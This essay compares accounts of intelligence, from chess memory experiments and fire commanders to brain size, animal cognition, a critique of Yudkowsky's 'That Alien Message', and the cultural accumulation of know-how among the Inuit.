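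Chase and Simon repeated the memory test with a master, a good amateur and a beginner. After one look at a position from the middle of a real game, with about 25 pieces on the board, the master put about 16 in the right place, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the experimenters scrambled the pieces at random, all three did worse than the beginner had done on real positions, and the master had no advantage.

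The master evidently didn't have a better memory for everything. Chase and Simon proposed that he saw familiar groups of four or five pieces, which they called chunks, and could hold about five chunks in mind at once, as anyone can. That would be enough for 20 pieces or more. He wasn't simply remembering famous games. In a further test he recognised four of nine positions but recalled those hardly better than the rest, at 83% against 79%.

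Chase and Simon's experiment had only three players, too few to reliably detect a small effect, and it missed one. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, collected 13 experiments with scrambled boards and found that the strongest group beat the weakest in all but Chase and Simon's. A player rated 400 points higher, which is a large gap in strength, recalls only about one more piece on a scrambled board, compared with about five more on a real one. Gobet and Waters, in *The Role of Constraints in Expert Memory*, again found an effect of skill in a test of 36 players.

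The correction supports the idea of chunks. A player who has stored many thousands of patterns will sometimes find one on a scrambled board by chance, and Gobet and Simon's computer simulations showed the same small advantage. Rival theories, which hold that masters remember a position by its general meaning, have trouble explaining this result. The Psychonomic Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo* points out that an expert might remember a real position as an Italian opening with pressure on the white squares, but a scrambled board has no such description. Still, these experiments measure memory. Chase and Simon thought that the same patterns also bring good moves to mind, which is plausible, but the players in their test didn't have to choose a move.

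### Klein's fire commanders

In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed experienced fire commanders about decisions they had made under pressure. The commanders said they had seldom compared options. They recognised what kind of fire it was, thought of something to do, imagined carrying it out to check that it would work, and did it. If they saw a problem, they adjusted the plan or moved on to another. Klein called this recognition-primed decision-making.

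In his best-known example, a lieutenant and his crew were spraying water on what looked like a simple kitchen fire. The fire didn't respond to the water as it should have, and the living room was too hot and strangely quiet. He ordered everyone out, and soon afterwards the floor collapsed. The fire was in the basement, and he hadn't known the house had one. James used much the same example in 1890, writing that an ordinary person at a fire is helpless because nothing in the scene stands out for him to act on, while a fireman sees at once where to start.

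Klein's evidence consists mostly of what people remembered afterwards, and a commander's bad feeling is less memorable when it turns out to be wrong. Klein later worked with Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for his research on errors of judgment, to decide when such intuitions deserve trust. In 2009 they agreed that the field must contain reliable signs and that the expert must have had enough practice and feedback to learn them. In James's terms, there has to be an M that regularly brings P. Where there isn't one, as may be true of picking individual shares, decades of experience can make people more confident without improving their judgment.

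### Yudkowsky's "That Alien Message"

In *That Alien Message*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), who writes about the risks of AI, claims that a better mind could get far more from the same evidence. He imagines a world where the average IQ is 140. One night the stars begin to flicker, one each second, in a pattern of bright and dim. After about a month and a half, people have received 4,194,304 bits, which seem to form a picture. They study it for ten years until the next picture comes. Eventually they work out the physics of the senders' universe, and later they gain control of the senders' world before anyone there suspects anything.

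Yudkowsky concludes that humans make very poor use of what they see. In his view, a superintelligence that reasoned ideally from evidence and had a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third video frame of a falling apple. It might still rate Newton's theory as more likely.

He is right that the theoretical limit on what one can learn from data is very high. One bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. But a small uncompressed webcam image, 640 by 480 pixels at 24 bits per pixel, has over seven million bits, far more than it would take to write down a physical theory that fits on a page.

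However, the bits have to be relevant to the question. At 30 frames a second, an apple dropped from rest falls about two centimetres between the first frame and the third. Near the Earth's surface, Einstein's corrections to Newton are of the order of one part in a billion, which over two centimetres is less than the width of an atom. The three frames are therefore almost useless for choosing between the two theories, as the colour of the casing was for the repairer's colleague.

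Yudkowsky could reply that he said only that the machine would consider general relativity. But a reasoner using Solomonoff induction, the ideal he appeals to, would consider every hypothesis that a computer could run, including general relativity, before it saw the apple. It would give each hypothesis a starting probability that halves with every extra bit in its shortest program. If general relativity's program were 100 bits longer than Newton's, the theory would start out 2¹⁰⁰ times less likely, and frames that both theories predict equally well wouldn't change that ratio. A real machine can't consider every hypothesis, so it would need some reason to consider curved spacetime when it saw the apple.

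The blogger titotal (2023) examined the claim at length in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, and the LessWrong discussion of the essay raised this question of simplicity. Newton's law takes far fewer symbols to write than Einstein's equations, and anyone programming a simulation of an apple falling in a room would presumably choose Newton's law. One opposing suggestion was that general relativity follows quite naturally from quantum field theory, the framework physicists use for particles. But a machine that had seen only an apple would first need some reason to believe in quantum field theory.

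Yudkowsky's story also gives its humans much more than cleverness. They have the best minds of a whole civilisation and ten years for each picture, and once the senders begin talking to them, half a billion years to the senders' three days. Much of their advantage is therefore raw capacity, and the mathematics they bring to the problem is accumulated capacity. Cleverness in the strict sense appears in a smaller detail, when brilliant students see only the first 32 rows of the picture and devise models that predict the other 224. Even in the story, thinking can't replace evidence. Two rival theories survive ten years of study, and people need the second picture to choose between them. The third forces a major revision.

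### Experience and new cases

Much of this evidence suggests that noticing is just accumulated experience. The chess master notices more on a real board because he has seen so many. Gobet and Simon cite a 1927 study in which leading masters did better than other people on tests that used chess material but not on other tests. A 2016 meta-analysis by Alexander Burgoyne and colleagues did find a modest correlation, about 0.24, between chess skill and fluid reasoning. James himself thought that a machinist sees the details of a machine shop, where a visitor sees only a confused whole, because familiarity has taught him to tell things apart.

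For familiar kinds of problem this seems largely correct, and some of the experience may be other people's, passed on through teachers and books. But experience can't be the whole explanation, because people with the same experience notice different things. Gick and Holyoak's students had all read the same story minutes earlier, but only some saw its use. People also have to notice things to gain experience from them. James describes a terrier whose owner found his boat full of dirty water and told the dog to fetch the sponge from the house. The dog did, although nobody had trained it to. James thought most terriers would never have noticed what the sponge was for, even after watching their owners clean boats just as often.

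James didn't count this as reasoning, though. He would have if the dog had failed to find the sponge and brought back a mop, because it would then have noticed that both soak up water. For James the mark of reasoning was the ability to deal with new facts, where a store of familiar patterns is least useful. Dennett made a similar point about AI programs that relied on stereotypes of common situations. They did well while the world fitted the stereotypes, but they couldn't recover when something odd happened.

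Einstein is probably the best example of cleverness as noticing what matters. Physicists had known since Newton that heavy and light bodies fall at the same rate, and most treated it as a convenient fact. In 1907 Einstein realised that a person in free fall would not feel his own weight. He took this to be the essential thing about gravity, and inferred that gravity must bend light. Other physicists had the same observations of falling bodies. But he needed a great deal of accumulated capacity to turn the idea into a theory. It took eight more years of work and a geometry that Bernhard Riemann had developed in the 1850s, which Einstein's friend Marcel Grossmann helped him find and use.

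Einstein had done much the same thing two years earlier. Every physicist knew that moving a magnet near a coil of wire produces the same current as moving the coil near the magnet, although the theory of the day explained the two cases differently. Einstein opened his 1905 paper on special relativity with that mismatch. One such discovery could be luck, since with thousands of physicists thinking about gravity, somebody might happen to fix on the right fact, but luck is less likely to explain two by the same person.

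## Raw capacity: speed, memory and size

When Einstein died in 1955, the pathologist Thomas Harvey removed his brain and found that it weighed 1,230 grams, somewhat less than the average man's. One brain proves little, but the result surprises people because they tend to assume that one mind is more intelligent than another if it has more processing resources. *Evolution of the human brain*, a review of how primate brains evolved, gives a clear version of this view, in which any intelligent system is limited by how much information it can combine, how many memories it can compare with that information, and how quickly it can do both.

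### Why one kind of capacity can't always replace another

Raw capacity has at least four parts. Speed is how many steps a mind takes in a second. Working memory is what it can hold and use at once, and storage is how much it can keep for later. Parallel processing is how many steps it can take at the same time.

Suppose a conference organiser has to put eight speakers in order. A colleague reads her seven rules over the phone, such as "Ann speaks before Bob", once each and in no particular sequence. Eight people can speak in 40,320 different orders, and it takes all seven rules to narrow these to one. But the organiser can hold only four rules in mind, which leave between 336 and 2,520 possible orders, depending on which four they are. Thinking for another week or a thousand times faster wouldn't help her, because nothing she remembers favours one of those orders over the rest. With a pencil,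 she could write down each rule as she heard it and then work through them one or two at a time.

Adding up a thousand numbers is the opposite kind of problem. The organiser only has to remember a running total, so more speed would help but more working memory hardly would. Ten clerks could also split the column and finish in about a tenth of the time. But ten people couldn't follow a treasure hunt ten times as fast as one person, because they need each clue to find the next. A computer chip takes billions of steps a second and a neuron can fire at most a few hundred times a second, but a brain has tens of billions of neurons working at once. Whether the chip or the brain has more capacity depends on whether the job can be divided.

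The organiser could also have managed without a pencil. On hearing that Ann speaks before Bob and Bob before Carol, she could remember the single run "Ann, Bob, Carol" and forget the two rules. Eight people can form at most four separate runs of two or more, so four places in memory would be enough, provided each could hold a whole run. She would need seven places only if she stored every rule separately.

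### Working memory, speed and test scores

Psychologists usually measure working memory by having people remember one thing while doing another, such as memorising words between sums. In 2005 Michael Kane, David Hambrick and Andrew Conway reanalysed 14 data sets covering more than 3,100 young adults and found a median correlation of 0.72 between working memory and reasoning. In the same year Phillip Ackerman, Margaret Beier and Mary Boyle pooled 86 samples and found a correlation of 0.48 between working memory and general intelligence. The higher figure comes from combining several tests of each ability and extracting what they have in common, which removes much of the noise in any single test. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, which is about a quarter for the lower estimate and about half for the higher.

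The link with speed is weaker. Ian Deary, Geoff Der and Graeme Ford (2001) tested 900 Scots in their fifties. Intelligence scores had a correlation of −0.31 with the time people took to press a button when a signal appeared, and −0.49 when they had to choose among four buttons. The correlations are negative because people with higher scores tended to take less time. Leah Sheppard and Philip Vernon (2008) found an average correlation of about −0.24 across 172 studies with more than 50,000 participants.

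Pressing a button leaves little room for a clever method, so the results on speed are fairly good evidence that raw capacity is related to test scores. Those results could also reflect attention or general health, though. Working memory is harder to interpret because people who have more of it also tend to use better strategies on Raven's matrices.

### Brain volume and what a correlation of 0.2 means

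The first study to compare brain size, measured from scans, with intelligence scores found a correlation of 0.51 among 40 college students in 1991. *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?* (Nave, Jung and colleagues, 2018) recounts how the estimates fell as samples grew. The largest meta-analysis, *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022), covers 86 studies and more than 26,000 people and gives a correlation of 0.24. Researchers can reasonably disagree about which studies to include and how to combine them, so Pietschnig and colleagues also ran the analysis in every way they considered defensible and got correlations from 0.10 to 0.37. Published correlations were slightly higher than unpublished ones, and Pietschnig and colleagues regard 0.24 as an upper limit.

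Nave and colleagues avoided selective publication by announcing their analysis in advance and running it on a new sample of 13,608 British adults. After allowing for sex, age, height, social position and other factors, they found a correlation of 0.19 between brain size and intelligence test scores. They had to use a short reasoning test from UK Biobank, a large health database, and an imprecise test makes any real correlation look weaker. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* combined four tests instead and found a correlation of 0.276 in 18,426 participants, according to the review *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*.

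These correlations are too consistent to be chance, but they don't help much in judging individuals. If the correlation is 0.24 and IQ scores have the usual standard deviation of 15, a person whose brain is one standard deviation larger than average can expect to score 3.6 points above average. Among people with brains of the same size, scores would still have a standard deviation of 14.6. If we picked two people at random, the one with the larger brain would have the higher score about 58% of the time. Pietschnig and colleagues give the example of two people whose IQs differ by 10 points, and attribute 0.9 of those points to brain size. That seems to be a slip, since 6% of 10 is 0.6, and 0.9 would be right for a gap of 15.

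The correlation also does not show that extra brain tissue causes higher scores. Good nutrition in childhood could increase both. Men have substantially larger brains than women on average, yet the sexes differ very little or not at all in average intelligence, so other features of the brain must be able to make up for smaller size. Pietschnig and colleagues conclude that the number of neurons alone is unlikely to explain why some people are more intelligent than others.

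Brain size can still matter to intelligence in general, even if it explains little of the difference between people. Most adults' brains are within about 10% or 20% of the average size, while a chimpanzee's is about a third of the size of ours. Similarly, height may not help a coach much in predicting which professional basketball player will score most, because nearly all of them are tall, but it may still be a large part of why they are professionals. We have to compare species to see what a big difference in capacity does.

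### Counting neurons

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counts neurons by dissolving brain tissue into a uniform soup and counting the cell nuclei in a small sample. She estimates that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons, fewer than the 100 billion cited in older books. About 16 billion of them are in the cerebral cortex, the outer layer that is heavily involved in reasoning and planning. The African elephant's brain is about three times as heavy as ours and has about 257 billion neurons, but only 5.6 billion are in the cortex. Herculano-Houzel thinks humans are more intelligent mainly because we have more cortical neurons.

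The long-finned pilot whale is a problem for her account. In 2014, a team using a different counting method estimated that its cortex has about 37 billion neurons, more than twice as many as the human cortex has. Either the estimate is too high, or a large number of cortical neurons isn't enough for high intelligence, or pilot whales are much more intelligent than anyone has shown.

### Cantlon and Piantadosi's case for a difference of degree

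*Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (Cantlon and Piantadosi, 2024) is the most thorough recent defence of raw capacity. Cantlon and Piantadosi define information capacity as how much information a mind can store and pass between its parts per unit of time. They argue that a general increase in it, probably due to a more densely packed cortex, is enough to explain language, mathematics, complex tools and the understanding of other people's beliefs. They call rival theories that credit one special ability, such as grammar or social reasoning, "silver bullets". A theory that credits grammar alone, for example, would do little to explain tool use.

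Their evidence is that other animals have some success at everything supposedly unique to humans, and that humans do better even on tasks that aren't specially human. In one such task, an animal sees three wooden objects and finds food under the odd one out. Chimpanzees needed 2,208 attempts to get it right 90% of the time, and monkeys needed 3,508. Children aged three to five needed 203, and six-year-olds 96. Cats and raccoons were still guessing after 4,800. When baboons had to repeat a series of locations, they did better than chance only with series of three or four, while people managed six.

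Cantlon and Piantadosi also compare a child and a bonobo who both learned from infancy to communicate with a keyboard of symbols. The child was about two when testing began, and over nine months her average utterance grew from 1.9 units of meaning to 3.2. The bonobo, Kanzi, was several years older, but his utterances stayed at about 1.15. He understood far more than he produced, and could tell a request to put water in the Coke from the reverse. He had trouble with "Give the peas and the sweet potatoes to Kelly", which has simple grammar but more things to keep in mind.

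Cantlon and Piantadosi argue that having more of the same capacity could give humans abilities that look entirely new, because a mind with too little memory can't detect some patterns. Someone who can hold only three letters can't see that AB repeats in ABAB, because three letters are too few to contain AB twice. They tested this with a program that looks for the shortest rule that would generate a sequence. If the rule is shorter than the sequence, there is a pattern to find, and if not, the learner can only memorise the sequence. Shorter rules generally began to appear only when sequences had more than four or five items. An analogy also has four parts (dog is to wolf as cat is to cougar), so a small increase in memory from three items to four might make analogy possible.

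This argument seems right about what too little memory would prevent, but it is less clear that apes are just below the threshold and humans just above it. Cantlon and Piantadosi report that children first grasp relations among four things at about 11, but they also suggest that children pass the threshold between three and five. They also rely on a theorem about computers. If a machine's memory grows more slowly than log(log *n*), where *n* is the length of its input, it can recognise only the simplest class of patterns, those it could check with a fixed number of memory states. It can't check, for instance, whether a string of *a*'s is followed by exactly as many *b*'s. But every brain has a finite memory, so in this strict sense humans have the same limit. The theorem illustrates how a quantity can change what is possible, but it doesn't show where apes stand.

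The number of attempts an animal needs also measures performance. A child might find the odd object in fewer attempts because she has more memory, is better at noticing that oddness is what matters, or has already played such games with adults. Cantlon and Piantadosi acknowledge that instruction explains part of children's advantage and that information capacity is hard to measure directly.

### Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli's case for a difference in kind

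Charles Darwin wrote that the human mind differs from those of the higher animals in degree and not in kind. Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), in *Darwin's mistake*, argue that he was wrong. They accept that our brains evolved from those of other apes and that animals perceive many relations, such as one thing being larger than another. But they claim that animals can't reason about relations separately from how the related things look. A person who understands "Ann is to Bob as the Earth is to the Moon" has noticed that each pair plays the same two roles, though Ann looks nothing like the Earth. They describe this ability as close to that of a *physical symbol system*, a term from early AI for a machine that builds structures out of symbols and manipulates them according to rules.

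Their best evidence comes from a matching task. An animal sees two identical shapes, AA, and has to choose another identical pair, BB, over a mixed pair, CD. Some baboons and pigeons learned to do this with arrays of 16 pictures, all the same or all different, but did worse when the experimenters used fewer pictures. They were apparently responding to how varied the display looked, rather than understanding sameness. Sixteen identical pictures have zero bits of variety and 16 different ones have log₂16 = 4 bits. With two pictures, the difference is only one bit, which is harder to see.

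This result counts against the view that animals lack only memory. Two pictures are easier to remember than 16, so the task should have become easier if memory were the obstacle.

Cantlon and Piantadosi reply that some animals pass the test with single pairs. Chimpanzees can do it once they have learned a plastic token for "same" and another for "different", and crows have done it without tokens. Penn and colleagues answer that if AA and BB both bring the same token to mind, a chimpanzee can match the tokens without comparing the relations. The crows' success, which came after Penn and colleagues wrote, is harder to dismiss. Even so, passing one matching task takes much less than using analogies freely.

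Other researchers thought the conclusion premature. Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, pointed out that nobody yet knows which early experiences lead children to think about relations, and that animals given those experiences might get better at it. Suddendorf (2008) attributed the apparent gap to the extinction of every species closely related to us. If *Homo erectus* and the Neanderthals were alive to be tested, we might see a series of small steps.

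Both sides think humans can do things that no other animal can, but they disagree about whether that took a new mechanism or only more of the old ones. Research on the front of the brain partly supports each side. *The prefrontal cortex*, a review comparing monkeys with humans, describes a continuum of functions and much better working memory in humans. But it also reports that working memory occupies a different part of the region in humans, and that an area at the very front has grown enormously, apparently along with more abstract thought. Comparing two relations probably requires a certain amount of working memory, but adding memory to a chimpanzee might not be enough to make it compare them, and nobody has been able to test this.

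### The student who remembered 79 digits

In the late 1970s the psychologists Anders Ericsson and William Chase came close to trying something similar with a person. They paid a student, known as S.F., to practise repeating strings of random digits that they read to him at one a second. He began with a span of seven, which is ordinary. After more than 230 hours of practice he could repeat 79, as Ericsson, Chase and Faloon (1980) reported in *Acquisition of a Memory Skill*. (Faloon was S.F. himself.)

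He was a keen long-distance runner, and early on he began to hear groups of digits as race times. He stored 3492 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, a near-record mile. He later treated groups that couldn't be times as ages or dates. This alone wouldn't have been enough, since seven groups of four digits make only 28. He also arranged the groups into larger groups, and those into larger ones still, so that he always knew where to look for the next time or age.

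The experimenters checked whether his memory itself had grown. After three months of practice, they read him consonants instead of digits, and his span dropped to about six. When they read him digits chosen so that he couldn't interpret them as race times, he fell back almost to where he had started. He also never put more than a few digits in a group or more than a few groups in a larger one. Each result suggests that his working memory did not grow. He improved by changing his method, which relied on long-term memory and years of knowledge about running.

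Like S.F., other experts can hold unusually long sequences in memory. Chase and Ericsson noted that people who are very good at mental arithmetic generally have two or three times the normal digit span, as a side effect of their skill. Expert telegraphers could fall 15 or 20 words behind an incoming Morse message and still write it down correctly.

But it is hard to deny that S.F.'s capacity grew by Cantlon and Piantadosi's definition. A random digit carries 3.32 bits, so he went from storing about 23 bits of a list to storing about 262. Cantlon and Piantadosi also write that training can substantially improve human memory capacity, and that words increase it by packing a complex meaning into one unit. This use of "capacity" is reasonable, but it counts a good method as capacity. If apes have less capacity in this sense, they may have less raw memory or poorer ways of packing things into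 it. In the experiment with series of locations, people seemed to remember the distances between the locations as well as the locations themselves, so part of their lead over the baboons may also have come from method.

How many items a person can repeat depends on how many groups she can hold and how many items she fits into each. Someone who repeats 12 digits might be holding six pairs or four groups of three. We can't tell which from the score alone, just as we couldn't tell a gifted child from a well-taught one by Cattell's *P*. *Memory span as a measure of individual differences in memory capacity* raises a further doubt about the digit test, a standard part of IQ tests. In its experiments, people's digit spans were related to how well they remembered the order of events but not to how many items they could remember.

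The letters settled the matter for S.F. because the experimenters could compare him with himself and knew he hadn't practised on letters. Two people will have had different amounts and kinds of practice with any material a tester chooses, and the difference will be greater between a person and a baboon. Training a whole group doesn't solve this problem. In 2016 Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme reviewed 87 publications on working-memory training and found that people improved at tasks like those they had practised but showed no convincing improvement in reasoning. They had probably learned methods for the tasks, as S.F. did, without gaining any general capacity.

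Reducing a person's capacity for a few minutes is easier than increasing it. In 2000 Holyoak and his colleagues showed people two drawings. In one, a man brings a woman food from a food bank. In the other, a woman feeds a squirrel. The researchers asked what in the second drawing goes with the woman in the first. People could choose the woman, who looks similar, or the squirrel, which is also being fed. Those who had to keep a string of digits in mind while they looked were less likely to choose the squirrel. They knew as much as before and were presumably no less clever, but with less working memory to spare they more often matched things by appearance, as Penn and colleagues think other animals always do.

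## Accumulated capacity: knowledge, skill, tools and culture

S.F.'s working memory stayed the same size, but he could do far more with it because he knew so much about running times. One could generalise this into an account of intelligence in which one mind is more intelligent than another if it has built up more knowledge, practised skills, concepts or tools that it can use.

The account needs the words "that it could use" because a store of knowledge can't apply what it contains. The British Library holds more than 170 million items, but it can't use them to diagnose a patient. Vastola's imaginary book gave its reader the right response to every situation, whereas readers in a real library have to find the right pages and work out what follows from them. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some medical articles reported unusually thick blood in people with Raynaud's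 syndrome, which makes the fingers cold and numb, and that other articles reported that fish oil makes blood thinner. Any library that took both sets of journals had held this information for years, but Swanson could find no article that connected the two findings. He suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a small trial three years later gave the idea some support.

### An expert who can no longer learn

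In *Why intelligence isn't a thing*, the engineer Eric Drexler writes that we call children intelligent because of what they can learn, and adults because of what they can do. A child may have few skills but pick up new ones quickly. An adult with anterograde amnesia, who can't form new long-term memories, may have great expertise but learn nothing.

The British conductor Clive Wearing came close to this. A brain infection in 1985 left him unable to remember anything for more than about half a minute, but he could still play the piano and conduct a choir. Henry Molaison lost nearly all ability to remember new facts and events when a surgeon removed parts of both his temporal lobes in 1953, though he could still learn some movements, such as tracing a star while watching his hand in a mirror. Two years after the operation he scored 112 on a standard intelligence test, slightly above his 104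 before it. The test evidently didn't measure how well somebody learns over days or years.

Suppose the older doctor at the clinic had the same injury. He would keep all his accumulated capacity, and his patients might notice no difference at first. Ten years later, he would still be prescribing drugs that other doctors had stopped using. Most people would say he lost part of his intelligence on the day of the injury, so they must count the ability to add to accumulated capacity as part of intelligence, as well as the capacity itself.

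Drexler thinks this matters for AI because developers usually train a system, test it and only then put it to work. A person learns while working, but a deployed model learns little beyond what it picks up within a conversation or keeps in notes. Anyone comparing a model with a new employee therefore has to decide whether to do so on the first day or after a year in the job.

### A genius from the year 600

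The 2025 post *Knowledge, Reasoning, and Superintelligence* describes almost the reverse of Drexler's expert. Its "naive genius" is an AI system that reasons far better than any person, perhaps with an IQ of 300 if the scale is meaningful that high, but has only the knowledge available in 600 AD.

This genius would do badly with the trembling patient. It might see that her bulging eyes and swollen neck had one cause, but nobody in the year 600 knew that the neck contains a gland, the thyroid, that controls how fast the body uses energy. Chinese physicians already treated swollen necks with seaweed, but the iodine in seaweed can make an overactive thyroid worse. Either doctor at the clinic would treat her better. But the genius would easily beat both doctors at a newly invented board game.

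The post also describes a system that reasons like a good present-day language model but knows what civilisation would know after a few hundred more years of progress. A patient should consult this system rather than the genius, but it is much harder to say whether it is more intelligent. People who ask that probably want to know which of the two would cope better with something new to both.

To make the contrast precise, the post adapts psychologists' terms to AI. *Crystallized knowledge* is any data object that encodes information relevant to a task, such as a trained neural network or a database that the system can consult. *Capacity for thought* is the computing power available for thinking a problem through, together with the algorithms that determine how the system spends it. *Crystallized intelligence* is how well the system performs with only a little capacity for thought, for example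 in a single pass through its network. *Fluid intelligence* is the improvement it gains from using all of it:

fluid intelligence = performance with full thought − performance with minimal thought

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 3,055 when it played the move its network ranked highest, and 5,185 when it also searched ahead. By these definitions, its crystallized intelligence was 3,055 points and its fluid intelligence was the 2,130 points that searching added.

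These definitions make the distinction measurable, but they don't separate cleverness from capacity, because capacity for thought includes both computing power and the method for using it. The subtraction can also produce strange rankings. Suppose one system answers 95% of a test correctly at once and 98% after thinking, while another answers 40% at once and 80% after thinking. The weaker system has 40 points of fluid intelligence and the stronger one has 3, perhaps only because the stronger one had so little room to improve. The two quantities also aren't independent. AlphaGo Zero's search used its network to evaluate every position it searched, so a network that had learned more would also have improved the search.

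According to the post, even a strongly superintelligent system would probably rely on stored knowledge, because working everything out from first principles each time would be wasteful, like deriving the multiplication table before every multiplication.

### Why Franklin's men starved

Much like the naive genius, some explorers could reason well but lacked the knowledge they needed. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, use such cases to argue that humans owe their success to learning from one another. They write that people may be smarter than other animals, but nobody is nearly smart enough to work out alone how to live in even one habitat.

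Their main example is King William Island in the Canadian Arctic, where the winter months average between −25 and −35 °C. The Inuit there made parkas from caribou skins taken in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness. There were no trees for firewood, so they burned seal fat in stone lamps with moss wicks. To catch a seal, a hunter found its breathing hole in the ice, smelled the hole to check that the seal still used it, laid a bit of down across the opening and waited, sometimes for hours, for the down to move.

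Sir John Franklin sailed to the region in 1845 with two ships, three years' food and an extensive library. Ice trapped the ships near the island. According to Robert Boyd in *Culture*, all 129 men died, mainly of starvation and scurvy, in a place where Inuit had raised families for at least 700 years. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island from 1903. He learned from the local Netsilik Inuit how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and his whole crew survived both winters.

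The comparison isn't quite fair to Franklin's men. Amundsen had only six companions, and the Inuit lived in small groups, in a habitat that Boyd and colleagues describe as unproductive even by Arctic standards. More than a hundred sailors might have gone hungry there even if they had all known how to hunt seals.

The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland provide a better comparison, because they were the same people before and after a loss of knowledge. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed many of their older members, and the survivors buried the dead with their possessions, as custom required. For about 40 years the group had no kayaks, bows or leisters (three-pronged fishing spears). They couldn't hunt caribou, and they caught few fish although the streams were full of them. They remembered that these tools existed but couldn't make them. When Inuit from Baffin Island arrived in about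 1862 and showed them how, they adopted the tools at once, and their numbers began to grow.

The Polar Inuit's performance fell in the 1820s and rose in the 1860s with their accumulated capacity, while their reasoning ability presumably stayed the same. They needed the kayak for 40 years and didn't reinvent it. This doesn't prove that they never could have, because a small group recovering from an epidemic may have had few people and little driftwood to spare for experiments.

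### Children, apes and a puzzle box

If culture explains so much, children should be especially good at learning from other people. Esther Herrmann and colleagues tested this in 2007 by giving the same tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half.

| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tasks (finding hidden rewards, comparing amounts, choosing tools) | 68% | 68% | 59% |
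| Social tasks (copying a solution, following a gaze, reading intentions) | 74% | 36% | 33% |

A child of that age already has a brain well over twice the size of a chimpanzee's, so the tie on the physical tasks counts against the view that raw capacity explains our intelligence. It supports Henrich's argument in Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023) that our capacity for culture is a specialised product of natural selection rather than simply a by-product of greater intelligence.

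However, the primatologist Frans de Waal pointed out that the experimenter in the social tasks was human, so the apes were dealing with another species while the children were dealing with their own. And on Cantlon and Piantadosi's odd-one-out task, which isn't social, children only slightly older learned about ten times faster than chimpanzees. Two-year-olds may have most of the brain tissue they will ever have but not yet be able to do much with it.

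Boyd and colleagues describe experiments in which a child or a chimpanzee watches an adult open a puzzle box to get a reward. The adult includes some steps that plainly do nothing. Chimpanzees mostly skip those steps, while children copy them all. By the definition of cleverness, the chimpanzee does better because it gets the same reward with less effort.

Copying every step of a procedure is useful when nobody can see what some of the steps are for. Bitter manioc, a root crop, contains cyanide, and people make it safe by long soaking and toasting. Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd, in *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages*, point out that amounts of cyanide too small to taste do serious harm over time. A cook who dropped the steps that seemed useless could slowly poison her family. But people who copy without understanding will also pass on practices that are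 useless or harmful.

### A wheel that improved without being understood

Maxime Derex and colleagues (2019) tried to produce this kind of progress in a laboratory. They gave French university students a wheel that had four spokes with a sliding weight on each. The students had to position the weights to make the wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The wheel's speed depends on how close the weights are to the axle and where its centre of mass starts.

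The students worked in chains of five. Each had five tries, and everyone after the first student began by seeing the previous student's last two arrangements and their speeds. Across 14 chains, the average speed on the last try rose from 123.6 metres an hour for the first student to 145.7 for the fifth. The maximum was about 154, so this was nearly three-quarters of the possible improvement. After their tries, the students looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster. The first students in the chains averaged 4.60 correct answers and the last averaged 4.47.

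In another 14 chains, students could also write down a theory for the next person. This made no clear difference to the wheels' speeds. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only six got one that covered both relevant factors, and 18 got one that covered neither. Students who inherited a theory about one factor understood that factor better and the other worse, partly because they stopped trying wheels that would have helped them learn about the other factor.

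The chains therefore built up something useful that no one in them fully understood. But Derex and colleagues note that the students tended to try arrangements that would give the wheel a good start, rather than moving the weights at random. So the students had useful intuitions that they may not have been able to state. A partial replication by François Osiurak and colleagues (2021) found that understanding did improve along with the wheel, which makes the original result look less general. The task was also easy to learn from, because every try produced an exact score within seconds, whereas a cook who makes a mistake preparing manioc may not find out for years.

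### How much individuals work out for themselves

Steven Pinker argued in *The cognitive niche* (2010) that individual reasoning makes human know-how possible. Other animals and plants can improve their defences only by evolving them over many generations, but people can invent a trap or find a way to remove a poison within a lifetime, because they reason about causes and effects. Language then lets them share what they know without losing it themselves.

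Pinker gives the example of the Yanomamö of the Amazon hunting armadillos. The hunters identify an active burrow from the insects around its entrance, burn old termite nest to fill it with smoke, and seal the other exits when smoke comes out of them. On one hunt they dug several holes and missed the armadillo each time. One man then tied a knot in a long vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it while his companions listened at the ground for the knot. They dug where they heard it and found the armadillo. As Pinker says, the hunters had inherited some of this reasoning and improvised some of it.

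Boyd and colleagues replied that sharing is less straightforward than it looks. Suppose that working out how to live in a place brings a person a benefit of 10 but takes away 3 through effort and mistakes, leaving 7. The first imitators copy people who have learned for themselves and get nearly 10 without that effort. As imitators become more common, they increasingly copy each other, and whenever the climate or the available game changes, more of them copy something out of date. Imitators keep spreading until they also average 7, so people end up no better off than if nobody had imitated.

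So copying helps a population only if it also leads to better ideas. Boyd and colleagues suggest that people learn for themselves when that is easy and copy others when it is hard, copy the most successful people, and start from what earlier generations improved. About half of small random changes to a decent bow will make it slightly better, but hardly anyone could design a good bow from scratch.

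They also describe how the Inuit of West Greenland developed the kayak keel. In 1824 a hunter named Jens Reimer wanted to shoot from his kayak without it veering off course, so he fixed a wooden plate to the stern in imitation of European ships' rudders. It didn't work very well. Younger hunters copied him anyway, but they were embarrassed by their crude versions and hid them below the waterline, where the plates turned out to keep the kayak steady. Reimer had identified the problem and reasoned his way to half of the solution. The younger hunters found the rest by accident, and small changes over 50 years improved it.

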